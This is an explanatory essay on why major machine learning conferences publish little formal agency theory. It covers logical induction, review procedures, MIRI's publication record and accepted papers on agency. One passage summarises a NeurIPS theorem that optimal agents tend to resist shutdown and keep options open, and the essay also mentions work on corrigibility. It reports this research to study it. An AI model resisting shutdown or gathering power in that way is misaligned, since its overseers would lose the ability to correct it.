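# Why machine learning conferences publish little formal theory of agency

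## What is formal agency theory, and how does a machine learning conference choose its papers?

Formal agency theory is mathematical work on what agents are and how they reason, decide and hold goals. An agent is anything that forms beliefs about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue some end, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. This work produces definitions, frameworks and theorems, while most machine learning research produces trained systems or measurements of them. The questions it studies predate computers. In work published in the 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that a person whose degrees of belief break those laws will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a related argument that a rational agent maximises expected utility.

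Agent foundations is the branch of formal agency theory that began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Researchers pursue it to make progress on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people want. Little of this work has appeared at the three big annual machine learning conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). These conferences do much of what journals do in other sciences, so machine learning researchers can easily miss theory that doesn't appear there. They may have examined the work and found it weak, they may never have examined it properly, or its authors may rarely have submitted it. Deciding between these explanations requires some knowledge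 of what the theory contains and how the conferences select papers.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), by five MIRI researchers, is a representative example of the theory. The paper addresses a gap in probability theory. Suppose someone knows exactly which program a computer is running, and knows that it computes the 87,653rd digit of π, but has not had time to work out the digit. They could settle the question by thinking, without observing anything new. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty because it assumes an ideal reasoner who already knows every theorem. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1+1=2" implies that it is a 7, so a reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2.

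Garrabrant and colleagues replace this ideal with a market. On each day *n*, the reasoner posts prices between 0 and 1 on statements in a formal language. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. A "deductive process", similar to a slow theorem prover, releases a growing list of proved statements, $D_n$. Traders are algorithms that produce a trading strategy for each day, and they buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*.

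The definition turns on what it means for a trader to exploit the market. Take the trader's cash and shares on a given day and value them in every way that the theorems proved so far leave open. Do this for all days and collect the results:

$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \leq n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big) \;:\; n \geq 1,\ \mathbb{W} \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \right\}$$

Here $T_i$ is the trade on day *i*, $\overline{\mathbb{P}}$ is the sequence of prices, and $\mathbb{W}$ is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every statement. The set $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ contains the assignments that agree with $D_n$ and respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if this collection of values is bounded below but not above, meaning the trader risks a limited amount and can gain without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits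 the market. A reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents and never changes the price, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover proves the statement on day *t*, the trader has risked at most 50 cents times *t* by then. Every later purchase brings a sure profit of 50 cents, so a logical inductor cannot keep the price at 50 cents forever. Traders can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the prover establishes that at least one of two statements is true but proves neither individually. Ten shares in one at 20 cents and ten in the other at 30 cents cost $5 together and are worth at least $10. A trader who can repeat that purchase indefinitely exploits the market, so prices must reflect logical relations between statements as well as proofs of single ones.

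Self-reference poses a serious problem for the scheme. One example is a statement that its own price is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy; otherwise it is false and they should sell. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents can therefore exploit any price. To prevent this, Garrabrant and colleagues require that a trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

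The main theorem is that, for any deductive process, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion. The proof constructs this sequence by listing all the efficiently computable traders, capping what each can lose, giving less weight to those further down the list, and adding their orders together into one giant trader. It then sets each day's prices so that the giant trader can gain at most a tiny amount. If any single trader could exploit these prices, the giant one could too, and the choice of prices prevents that.

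This one condition implies many other properties. Prices converge, because if a price swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying low and selling high. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems, a logical inductor learns to price them near $1, often long before they are proved. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is a 7. Its beliefs about its own current probabilities also become accurate. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the work. They designed the criterion to secure two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and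 the other ten followed as consequences.

The theorem does not supply a usable algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and the runtime "abysmal". Most of the guarantees hold only in the long run, and there is no general way to calculate how long that is. They prove this last point by contradiction. Suppose a program could compute, for any provable statement, a day after which its price stays above 99 cents, or above any other mark short of a dollar. One could then find out whether an arbitrary statement has a proof by searching for one while watching for a price that is still below a mark after the day computed for it. One of the two searches would always succeed, since the price of an unprovable statement stays some distance below $1. But no program can decide provability in general for theories rich enough to describe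 computation, so the supposed program cannot exist. The paper's evidence consists of proofs, and there is no benchmark on which a logical inductor beats a rival method.

The paper compares its theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. No computer can run Solomonoff's method in full, but its basic recipe (consult many experts, reward the accurate ones, penalise complexity) is now common in machine learning. The paper expresses the hope that its own theory will also lead to practical methods, and argues that engineers will find it easier to build reliable systems if they can relate their shortcuts to an ideal method with known good behaviour. It is particularly concerned with systems that must reason about themselves, for which it considers both formal logic and standard probability theory inadequate. The hope is open to doubt, but readers have to judge such a paper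 on claims of this sort, and no experiment in the paper helps them do so.

### From submission to decision

The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Stuff That's Happened*, described *Logical Induction* as a "major 130-page paper". NeurIPS limits submissions to its main track, its principal stream of peer-reviewed papers, to nine pages. NeurIPS (2026) describes the whole procedure in a handbook for authors and reviewers. The limit excludes references and appendices, which leaves space for proofs, but reviewers don't have to read supplementary material. Authors remove their names from their submissions. Since 2026 they also choose a contribution type, which tells reviewers how to read the criteria. One of the five types is "Theory", for papers that contribute mainly through analyses and proofs.

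Reviewers then bid for papers they want to review, and software combines the bids with other information to match papers to reviewers. In 2025 the organisers gave the bids less weight and relied more on the automatic matching, because some reviewers had used bids to collude with authors. A reviewer who feels unqualified to judge a paper should tell the area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection.

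Each reviewer then writes an assessment and gives marks from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, with an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Only those who choose 5 state that they checked the mathematics carefully, while those who choose 1 are making an educated guess about a paper that was outside their area or hard to follow. The handbook advises area chairs to judge a review by its quality and to discount the confidence score, which "may be more a measure of personality".

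Before the authors reply, the area chair writes a first summary of what would have to change for the paper to be accepted. NeurIPS introduced this step in 2026. The authors can answer each review in up to 10,000 characters and report new results, but they cannot submit a revised paper. Discussion follows, first with the authors and then without them. The area chair settles on a recommendation with a senior area chair, and the program chairs, who run the whole selection, handle difficult cases. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the judgment of area chairs "largely determines our program".

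An area chair's judgment can differ from the reviewers' scores. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), area chairs often argued for papers that reviewers disliked, and often succeeded. Other papers with high ratings were rejected because an area chair found a serious flaw late in the process. The program chairs deny that they turned good papers away for lack of room, and say they accepted comfortably fewer than the venue could hold. If that is right, a theory paper in 2025 had to meet a standard rather than compete for a fixed number of places.

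Machine learning conferences choose from a very large number of papers. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid main-track submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, and accepted 5,290 (24.5%). ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions and 5,355 acceptances (27.4%) for its 2026 conference. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, so the acceptance rate among papers that received a final decision was closer to 39%. ICML (2026) reports 24,661 main-track submissions and 6,552 acceptances (just under 27%).

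NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs in 2025, or about 13 submissions per area chair. Mao (2026) reports in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* having 16 papers to handle, more than at any earlier conference, and fitting them in around a job and weekends. Under these conditions, some papers on unusual subjects probably don't get a patient reading. But roughly three in four submissions are not accepted, so a single rejection is not good evidence of prejudice.

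### Barriers, judgments and missing submissions

Explanations for why these conferences publish little formal agency theory fall into three kinds. A sociological barrier is an obstacle that would remain even if every reviewer understood the work and thought it correct and important. A substantive judgment is a view, open to evidence and argument, that the work is wrong, minor or irrelevant. A supply-side cause is a reason authors do not write or submit a paper.

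A barrier, as opposed to a judgment, is an obstacle that would remain even if a paper's reviewers were fully informed about it and favoured it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewer attached to each had used a language model for reviewing after agreeing not to. This rule is a clear example of a barrier because it applied regardless of a paper's quality. The nine-page limit is also a barrier, although it restricts papers rather than excluding them. Even if reviewers had admired *Logical Induction*, most of it would have had to move into appendices.

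Suppose a reviewer dismisses logical induction on the grounds that a guarantee with no calculable deadline is useless to an engineer. This is a substantive judgment. The authors could reply with the example of Solomonoff, and the reviewer would stop opposing the paper if persuaded. A low score from someone who did not follow the paper is also a substantive judgment, since the reviewer still holds a view about its worth and better information might change it. But such a score is very weak evidence about the paper. Better information might also confirm the low score, so it would be wrong to attribute every such review to bias.

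A single rejection often reflects both the reviewers' judgement of the work and the community's interests. Under "significance", NeurIPS reviewers consider whether a paper advances understanding and whether other people are likely to build on it. One reviewer may give a low mark because the theorem seems slight. Another may admire the theorem but give the same mark because they correctly expect few people at the conference to work on anything related. A higher opinion of the theorem would raise only the first mark. NeurIPS's organisers acknowledge the problem, telling area chairs that "Unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't". The score alone doesn't show the reviewer's reason. The written reviews might, but NeurIPS publishes them automatically only for accepted papers. Reviews of a rejected paper become public only if the authors ask within two weeks of the decision.

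Supply-side causes are even harder to detect, because a paper that nobody submits is not counted in any acceptance rate. They can also result from the other two kinds of cause. For example, authors may hold back a paper because they expect reviewers to find it alien, or because they suspect it is not good enough. Other supply-side causes have nothing to do with conferences. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep its results internal unless someone chose to release them, partly to free its researchers for what it calls deconfusion, which means making a muddled concept clear enough to reason about.

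## How much formal agency theory do these conferences publish, and what got it in?

MIRI lists 52 articles and reports for 2014 to 2018, the last five years before its new policy took hold. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, NeurIPS 2018) was the only one to appear in the main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Some of the 52 have little to do with agency, such as a case study of the physicist Leó Szilárd and nuclear weapons, but one paper is a small share even of the mathematical ones. That paper is also only partly MIRI's, since Armstrong and Mindermann did the work at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and gave MIRI as a further affiliation.

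### Where the other papers went

Most of the mathematical papers that reached an outside venue went to specialists in logic, philosophy or artificial general intelligence. Fallenstein and Kumar published a paper on theorem provers that reason about themselves at the 2015 Interactive Theorem Proving conference. The conference on Artificial General Intelligence, a much smaller meeting than NeurIPS, published four of the papers between 2014 and 2016. The short version of *Logical Induction* appeared at the 2017 conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge. *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* published Critch's work on Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, in 2019. *The Journal of Philosophy* published Soares and Levinstein's paper on decision theory, "Cheating Death in Damascus", in 2020. Several others appeared at workshops, including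 "Corrigibility", a paper on AI systems that accept correction from their operators.

MIRI lists no journal, conference, workshop or book for 25 of the 52, including the full version of *Logical Induction* and "Functional Decision Theory", which both stayed on the preprint server arXiv. Much of this work is therefore missing from every peer-reviewed venue, and an explanation that mentions only machine learning conferences will be incomplete.

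Two papers came closer to the machine learning mainstream. Both appeared in 2016 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a selective conference whose subject overlaps heavily with machine learning. One, by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, solves a problem about players who learn about each other by Bayesian reasoning. Each player must start by giving some probability to the strategy the other really uses, which is hard to arrange because each strategy depends on reasoning about the other. The paper constructs a class of strategies rich enough to contain the players' own best responses. It is roughly as abstract as logical induction, and UAI accepted it.

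It is not clear how many of the 52 papers were submitted to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. MIRI's publication list records where papers appeared but not rejections, so the only submission it confirms is Armstrong and Mindermann's, which was accepted. MIRI's *Revisions*, a partial history of edits to its papers, mentions changes made for an artificial general intelligence conference, a workshop and *The Journal of Philosophy*, but none for these three conferences. This is weak evidence that the researchers were aiming for other venues, since a rejection from NeurIPS might not appear in either record.

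Some work never became a paper on MIRI's list. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2018) described its recent public results in agent foundations as "relatively small" compared with two forthcoming papers. One came out on arXiv in 2019 as "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems". The other, by Nate Soares, was to be about "tiling agents", which build successors that share their goals, but it does not appear on the list.

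### Agency papers that the main tracks accepted

The three conferences have accepted formal work on agency from other authors. Most of it uses the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The model consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

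*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies the old worry that a capable AI system would resist shutdown and gather resources whatever its goal. It proves that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. For example, suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and pick one of three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the largest reward falls on one of the three states reached by staying on, so the best policy is to stay on. The theorem extends this counting argument to much more complicated environments. Critch, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote *Logical Induction*.

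NeurIPS gave the paper a spotlight, but that doesn't establish that its result helps with alignment. In 2023 Turner added a note to an earlier blog post on the work, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that it gave an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. By then Turner and Tadepalli (2022) had published a follow-up covering non-optimal agents in the NeurIPS main track.

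In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks a designer can specify through rewards. They start from Richard Sutton and Michael Littman's "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals can be understood as maximising a sum of rewards. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the histories that policies produce. For each definition, they prove that some tasks cannot be captured by any reward that depends only on the current step.

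In a small example, an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants it to press the same colour in both rooms and doesn't mind which. Each reward depends only on the room and the button, so a policy's total is one amount for the first room plus another for the second. The totals for red–red and blue–blue therefore have the same sum as those for red–blue and blue–red, so no choice of rewards can put both matching policies above both mismatched ones.

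The paper also gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists, and it includes an empirical study. It won one of six Outstanding Paper awards at NeurIPS that year, when the conference received 9,122 submissions and accepted 2,334. At ICML 2023, Bowling, Martin and colleagues took up the same hypothesis in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They showed that rewards can express a designer's preferences if and only if those preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and one further condition on how they carry over time.

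In 2021, NeurIPS also accepted *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, on a subject close to MIRI's interests. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has filled a box according to what it expects the agent to choose, and philosophers disagree about what the agent should do. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues note that such problems had been largely ignored in reinforcement learning. They study agents that estimate the value of each action and choose accordingly, and prove that if such an agent settles on a policy, the policy's actions are optimal given that the agent follows it. Their practical example is a self-driving car that other drivers cut off because they know it avoids risks.

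Other results show what an agent must have learned if it performs well. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent whose decisions stay close to optimal across a large set of changes to its environment. They prove that it must have learned an approximate causal model of the process generating its data, and that the model is exact if the agent is optimal. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to agents whose actions affect their environment in a NeurIPS paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

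Alignment researchers consider this question part of their field. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, a post written during an agent foundations fellowship, places the 2024 paper within the "selection theorems" agenda, in which researchers try to prove that agents selected for some kind of success must have certain internal properties.

These papers are a sample, and a full search would find more. But we found only three agency papers among the 2,334 at NeurIPS 2021, or about one in 780. Formal agency theory is rare in the main tracks, and most of what appears there comes from outside MIRI.

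### The 2025 theorem on world models

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, ICML 2025) contains the result closest to a general theorem about agents. "Model-free" reinforcement learning systems learn which actions work without being explicitly trained to predict what happens next. The paper examines whether such a system must still learn a predictive model to pursue many different goals.

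The environment in the theorem is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues express goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens now, next or eventually. Goals can be chained, as in "reach the kitchen, then reach the door", and a goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in the chain. Goals can also be alternatives, so that achieving either counts as success.

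Consider every goal of depth up to $n$, where $n$ is more than 1. The theorem requires that the agent's chance of achieving each one be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance that any policy could have. If $\delta$ is 0.1, for example, the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. Write $P_{ss'}(a)$ for the true probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. Anyone who knows the agent's policy can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ that satisfies

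$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is within about 17 percentage points of the truth if the agent can handle goals of depth 21. At depth 2,001, it is within 2 points.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice of two bets. Suppose the agent will try action $a$ from state $s$ $m$ times. With one opening move, it succeeds if the attempts lead to $s'$ at most $r$ times. With another, it succeeds if they do so more than $r$ times. The opening move therefore shows which outcome the agent's policy favours. A competent agent bets on "more than $r$" when $r$ is small and switches to "at most $r$" when $r$ is large. The value of $r$ at which it switches, divided by $m$, is the estimate of the probability that $a$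 leads from $s$ to $s'$.

An agent with a failure allowance of $\delta$ can switch in the wrong place, but not very far from the right one, because a larger error would mean taking bets with much worse odds than the alternative. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its average, turns this into the bound. The 2 and the $n-1$ in the bound appear because each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for returning to $s$ to take the action and one for the result, and the opening move uses another. This argument also relies on the assumptions that the environment lets the agent return to $s$ and that the probability is the same on every attempt.

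The bound does not cover agents that are competent only at goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues show that those agents need not have learned a model. In this theorem, "model" means only the probabilities that an outsider can work out from the agent's choices. The agent might not store them in any recognisable form or consult them when it acts. But the theorem needs no assumption about how the agent was built or trained, so it applies equally to a neural network and a hand-written program.

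*Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, by Goyal and Yadav, extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe, provided that it can start over. The paper is in ICML's 2026 programme, though possibly at a workshop rather than in the main track.

### What reviewers praised and asked for

NeurIPS has published the reviews of two of the earlier accepted papers on agency. One, by Armstrong and Mindermann, is about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. Behaviour depends on both a person's preferences and how they plan. Someone who eats cake may like cake and choose sensibly, or may hate cake and reliably choose the worst option. Both accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no amount of observation can tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann argue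 that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because several absurd accounts are nearly as simple as any account of the behaviour can be, while the true one has to describe all the quirks of human planning.

The three reviewers of *Occam's razor* disagreed about its value. One praised its "excellent quality, originality, and significance", and liked that the results applied to many existing methods and gave a reason for further work on human biases. Another doubted that it would have much impact, because no human performed any task in the paper and it offered few solutions. The third called the point about simplicity "novel and important", but said that an earlier paper had already proved one of the theorems and that the argument about simplicity relied on a strong, unjustified assumption. This reviewer raised the score after reading the authors' reply.

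*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had a similar reception. It describes a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. It shows that a person who knows how the robot learns may do better by teaching it than by demonstrating the best behaviour. Reviewers liked the framework and the insight but were less impressed by the theorems, which one called "quite straightforward" and another did not find "particularly deep". A reviewer who doubted the overall contribution also thought one proof in the supplement was either wrong or unclear. The paper included an experiment in a simulated grid, but one reviewer asked for real data.

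Both papers got in despite complaints that *Occam's razor* lacked experiments and that the cooperative game's theorems were shallow. The cooperative game's main attraction was a new way of setting up a problem. The ICLR committee also rewarded foundational work. In *ICLR 2024 Outstanding Paper Awards*, Choi, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave Richens and Everitt's paper one of eleven honourable mentions for its progress on "theoretical foundations" and its potential implications in related fields.

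However, these reviews are all of accepted papers. Reviewers may have made the same complaints about other agency papers and rejected them for those reasons. It would take reviews of both groups to know how much the lack of an experiment usually lowers a paper's chances of acceptance.

### What the accepted papers have in common

The accepted papers mostly use a model that reviewers already know. A reinforcement learning researcher already knows what Abel and colleagues mean by a reward or a policy, and can test the theorem on a small example like the two rooms. Readers of *Logical Induction* have to learn about deductive processes, markets in mathematical statements and traders before they can understand the main claim. That takes considerable effort, particularly for someone with several other papers to review.

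Most of them also answer a question that machine learning researchers were already asking. Sutton had stated the reward hypothesis by 2004. People had argued for years over whether agents need world models and whether generalising to new situations requires causal reasoning. A theorem that settles part of an existing argument already has an audience. By contrast, few people at NeurIPS were asking how to assign probabilities to unproved theorems.

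Many of the authors work at well-known laboratories. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* had seven authors, five of them at DeepMind, according to the computer science department where Littman teaches (Brown CS, 2021). Richens and Everitt are also at Google DeepMind. Reviewers don't see authors' names, so working at a famous laboratory should not directly raise a paper's score. It probably helps indirectly, because these researchers have colleagues who know what reviewers expect, and publishing at conferences is a normal part of their work.

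None of these features is necessary. Bell and colleagues took up a problem from philosophical decision theory that reinforcement learning had mostly neglected, and one of them, Linda Linsefors, was an independent researcher. But they translated the problem into decision processes and asked how familiar learning algorithms would behave in it. Their paper suggests that work on an unfamiliar question can be accepted if it connects the question to methods the audience uses.

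The accepted papers alone are not enough to establish that agent foundations papers fail because they lack these features. Perhaps nearly everyone who submits theory about agents uses Markov decision processes, in which case the rejected papers would look much the same. To learn whether the features improve a paper's chances, one would have to compare accepted papers with rejected ones.

### Why the count can't separate rejection from non-submission

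A group may publish few papers at a conference because it writes few, submits few of those it writes, or has most of its submissions rejected. Suppose a group writes 40 papers and the conference publishes one. If the group submitted all 40, the result suggests that reviewers were unusually hostile. If it submitted only four, it did as well as the average author, since these conferences accept roughly a quarter of submissions.

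The small number of papers makes the problem worse. MIRI counted only ten papers directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. If its researchers had submitted all ten, and each paper had an independent one-in-four chance of acceptance, the probability of no acceptances would have been about 6%, so getting none would have been reasonable evidence that their papers did worse than average. If they had submitted only three, the probability would have been 42%, and getting none would have been very weak evidence.

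The publication record doesn't show whether an accepted paper was rejected earlier. Turner posted the first version of the power-seeking paper in December 2019, and it appeared at NeurIPS two years later. He and his coauthors may have spent that time improving it, or other conferences may have rejected it first.

ICLR has kept rejected submissions public since its 2017 conference, so a systematic search could show whether agent foundations researchers submitted papers there. For NeurIPS and ICML in the same years, someone would have to check the organisers' files or ask the authors.

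## Do reviewing criteria that favour measured results shut it out?

*Logical Induction* has no experiments, and a reviewer complained that Armstrong and Mindermann's paper had none either. Machine learning conferences may publish little formal theory of agency because reviewers want measurements, which people who work on the theory rarely have. This explanation is right only if reviewers prefer measured results strongly enough to reject papers that consist of proofs.

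### The values in influential papers

The most detailed evidence for the preference is several years old. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and recorded every property that each paper's authors presented as desirable. They read each abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and annotated more than 3,500 sentences. They began with a few values from earlier work on ethics and user rights, and added others as they found them. Pairs of annotators read 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of their annotations, though their agreement about which values a whole paper contained was only moderate.

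Performance came first, in 96% of the papers, followed by generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). Authors who claimed novelty usually meant a new method or theoretical result, and very few offered a new philosophical argument or synthesis. *Logical Induction* does badly on much of this list. It has no performance figures, its algorithm is far too slow to use, and most of the past work it builds on comes from logic and philosophy.

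But these percentages describe what successful authors emphasise, which may differ from what reviewers require. Birhane and colleagues argue that the two are connected, because authors write to win the approval of reviewers from their own community. That seems right, but the sample contains no rejected papers and no obscure accepted ones, and papers probably get cited more when other people can run their methods. A later study of abstracts from across computer science, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), leaves the link between values and citations for future work.

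An emphasis on performance doesn't require an experiment either. One sentence that Birhane and colleagues quote as an example of "performance" begins "We prove" and concerns a simple training procedure that uses unlabelled data to make a model accurate on deliberately misleading inputs, without extra labels. One of their examples of "efficiency" describes an exact algorithm for computing a mathematical function. Theorists can therefore appeal to the values the field favours by proving results about accuracy, speed or the amount of data a method needs, though this is harder to do with a theorem about what it means to reason well.

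### Benchmarks, theorems and ideas

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, published in the ICML proceedings. The paper describes two dominant kinds of research. In "benchmark-driven engineering", people build a system and report a better score on a standard test. In "idealized theory", they prove theorems about simplified settings, such as infinitely wide neural networks. Diaz-Rodriguez thinks reviewers can reject a good idea because it has neither a large benchmark result nor an impressive theorem.

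This only partly supports the simple explanation. If reviewers are too easily impressed by intricate mathematics, as Diaz-Rodriguez believes, *Logical Induction* ought to have an advantage. Diaz-Rodriguez's paper is also an argument, not a survey of actual reviews. Its main example of unfair reviewing is a hypothetical study of language models, which imagined reviewers criticise for using old models and too few metrics.

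Diaz-Rodriguez wants researchers to start from an idea about how a learning system works, derive a "signature" it predicts in modern models, and design an experiment to look for that signature. One of the examples is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. They showed that an infinitely wide network trains like a much simpler linear model, whose behaviour depends on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs (the "kernel"). If this carries over to real networks, their early training should resemble the linear model's, and more closely in wider networks. In 2019, Lee and colleagues found this pattern in experiments on networks that classify images.

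On this view, reviewers should judge the clarity and scope of an idea separately from its performance numbers and formal sophistication. They should check that data, simulations or counterexamples could contradict it. They should not demand large experiments when the main contribution is theoretical or conceptual, or reject a paper mainly because it lacks a record score or a fully general theorem.

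A reviewer who followed this advice could not dismiss *Logical Induction* merely for having no benchmark, but might still ask what signature it predicts in modern models. It predicts none, because the theory sets a standard for reasoning and makes no claim about how any existing system works. Someone could ask a language model for the probability that a distant digit of π is a 7 and see whether it answers 10%, but a bad answer would not count against the theorem. It would not show that the model falls short of the standard either, because changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it meets the logical induction criterion. Diaz-Rodriguez accepts that some theory deserves support even if it doesn't explain current models, and calls that "an important and legitimate agenda", but the proposal is about something else.

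### The 2026 contribution types

NeurIPS has since changed its own rules in a way that bears directly on papers without experiments. In *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026*, NeurIPS (2026) describes the five categories from which authors of main-track papers now choose:

- General, which should cover most submissions.
- Theory, for papers that contribute mainly through analyses and proofs.
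- Use-Inspired, for approaches that meet the needs of a particular real-world application.
- Concept & Feasibility, for highly novel ideas that are too big to validate in one paper.
- Negative Results, for papers that explain why something fails or cannot be done.

Reviewers fill in the same form for every type, and nobody can change a paper's type after submission.

In its *Reviewing Guidelines*, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers of Theory papers that "Empirical validation is not necessary" and that they shouldn't penalise a paper for lacking it. Under the guidelines, a theory paper can be significant mainly by making progress on a problem that the community already studies or by proposing a rigorous new framework or definition for studying interesting phenomena. The second is close to what agent foundations researchers try to do.

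Concept & Feasibility is a riskier choice for papers on formal theory of agency, though it might look like an even better fit. Reviewers must hold papers in this category to a higher standard of originality and significance, and look for the potential to change how people approach an important class of problems. The claims need strong support, which can come from a combination of experiments, analysis and conceptual argument. This part of the guidelines does not protect papers that have no experiments. Both of NeurIPS's examples had some. One introduced a new kind of neural network and tried it on image tasks based on handwritten digits, and the other introduced a fast approximate method for Bayesian statistics and ran it on large datasets.

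The Negative Results category also suits some agency theory. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences resembles one of NeurIPS's examples, a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. The bar is again high, because the result must contradict a widely held belief, and reviewers should not count it as significant if few people would have wanted the corresponding positive result.

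It is too early to tell whether any of this has changed which papers get in. NeurIPS does not appear to have published submissions or acceptances by contribution type. Its newsletter of 8 November 2026, a month before the conference, gives figures for tutorials and for papers from journals, but not for the five types (NeurIPS, 2026). Even a high acceptance rate for Theory would be little evidence that papers on agency get in, since most of the papers in that category could be about how neural networks learn.

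### Logical induction under the Theory criteria

If Garrabrant and colleagues had submitted the short version of their paper to NeurIPS in 2026 and chosen Theory, the reviewers would have applied the usual four criteria.

Under quality, the main requirement is that the mathematics be correct. Reviewers don't have to verify every line but should examine the core arguments closely enough to be confident in them. Here that is feasible, because the central argument is short. The giant trader in the proof runs a copy of every trader $k$ under every whole-dollar loss limit $b$, and shrinks each copy's trades by a factor of $2^{-k-b}$. The most that all these copies can lose together is

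$$\sum_{k \geq 1}\sum_{b \geq 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b \;=\; 2$$

dollars. If any single trader could exploit the market, it could also do so under some loss limit, and the giant trader would collect a fixed fraction of its unlimited profits, which the choice of prices rules out. A reviewer would also have to check that suitable prices always exist and that a computer can find them, but the overall logic takes no special knowledge of agent foundations.

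The paper is first vulnerable on its choice of assumptions, which is also part of quality. The traders must run in polynomial time, while the reasoner only has to finish each day's calculation eventually. A reviewer could object that the reasoner avoids exploitation only because it can compute for so much longer than the traders. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose their definitions for theoretical clarity, not efficiency. They don't specify the runtime, since it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices.

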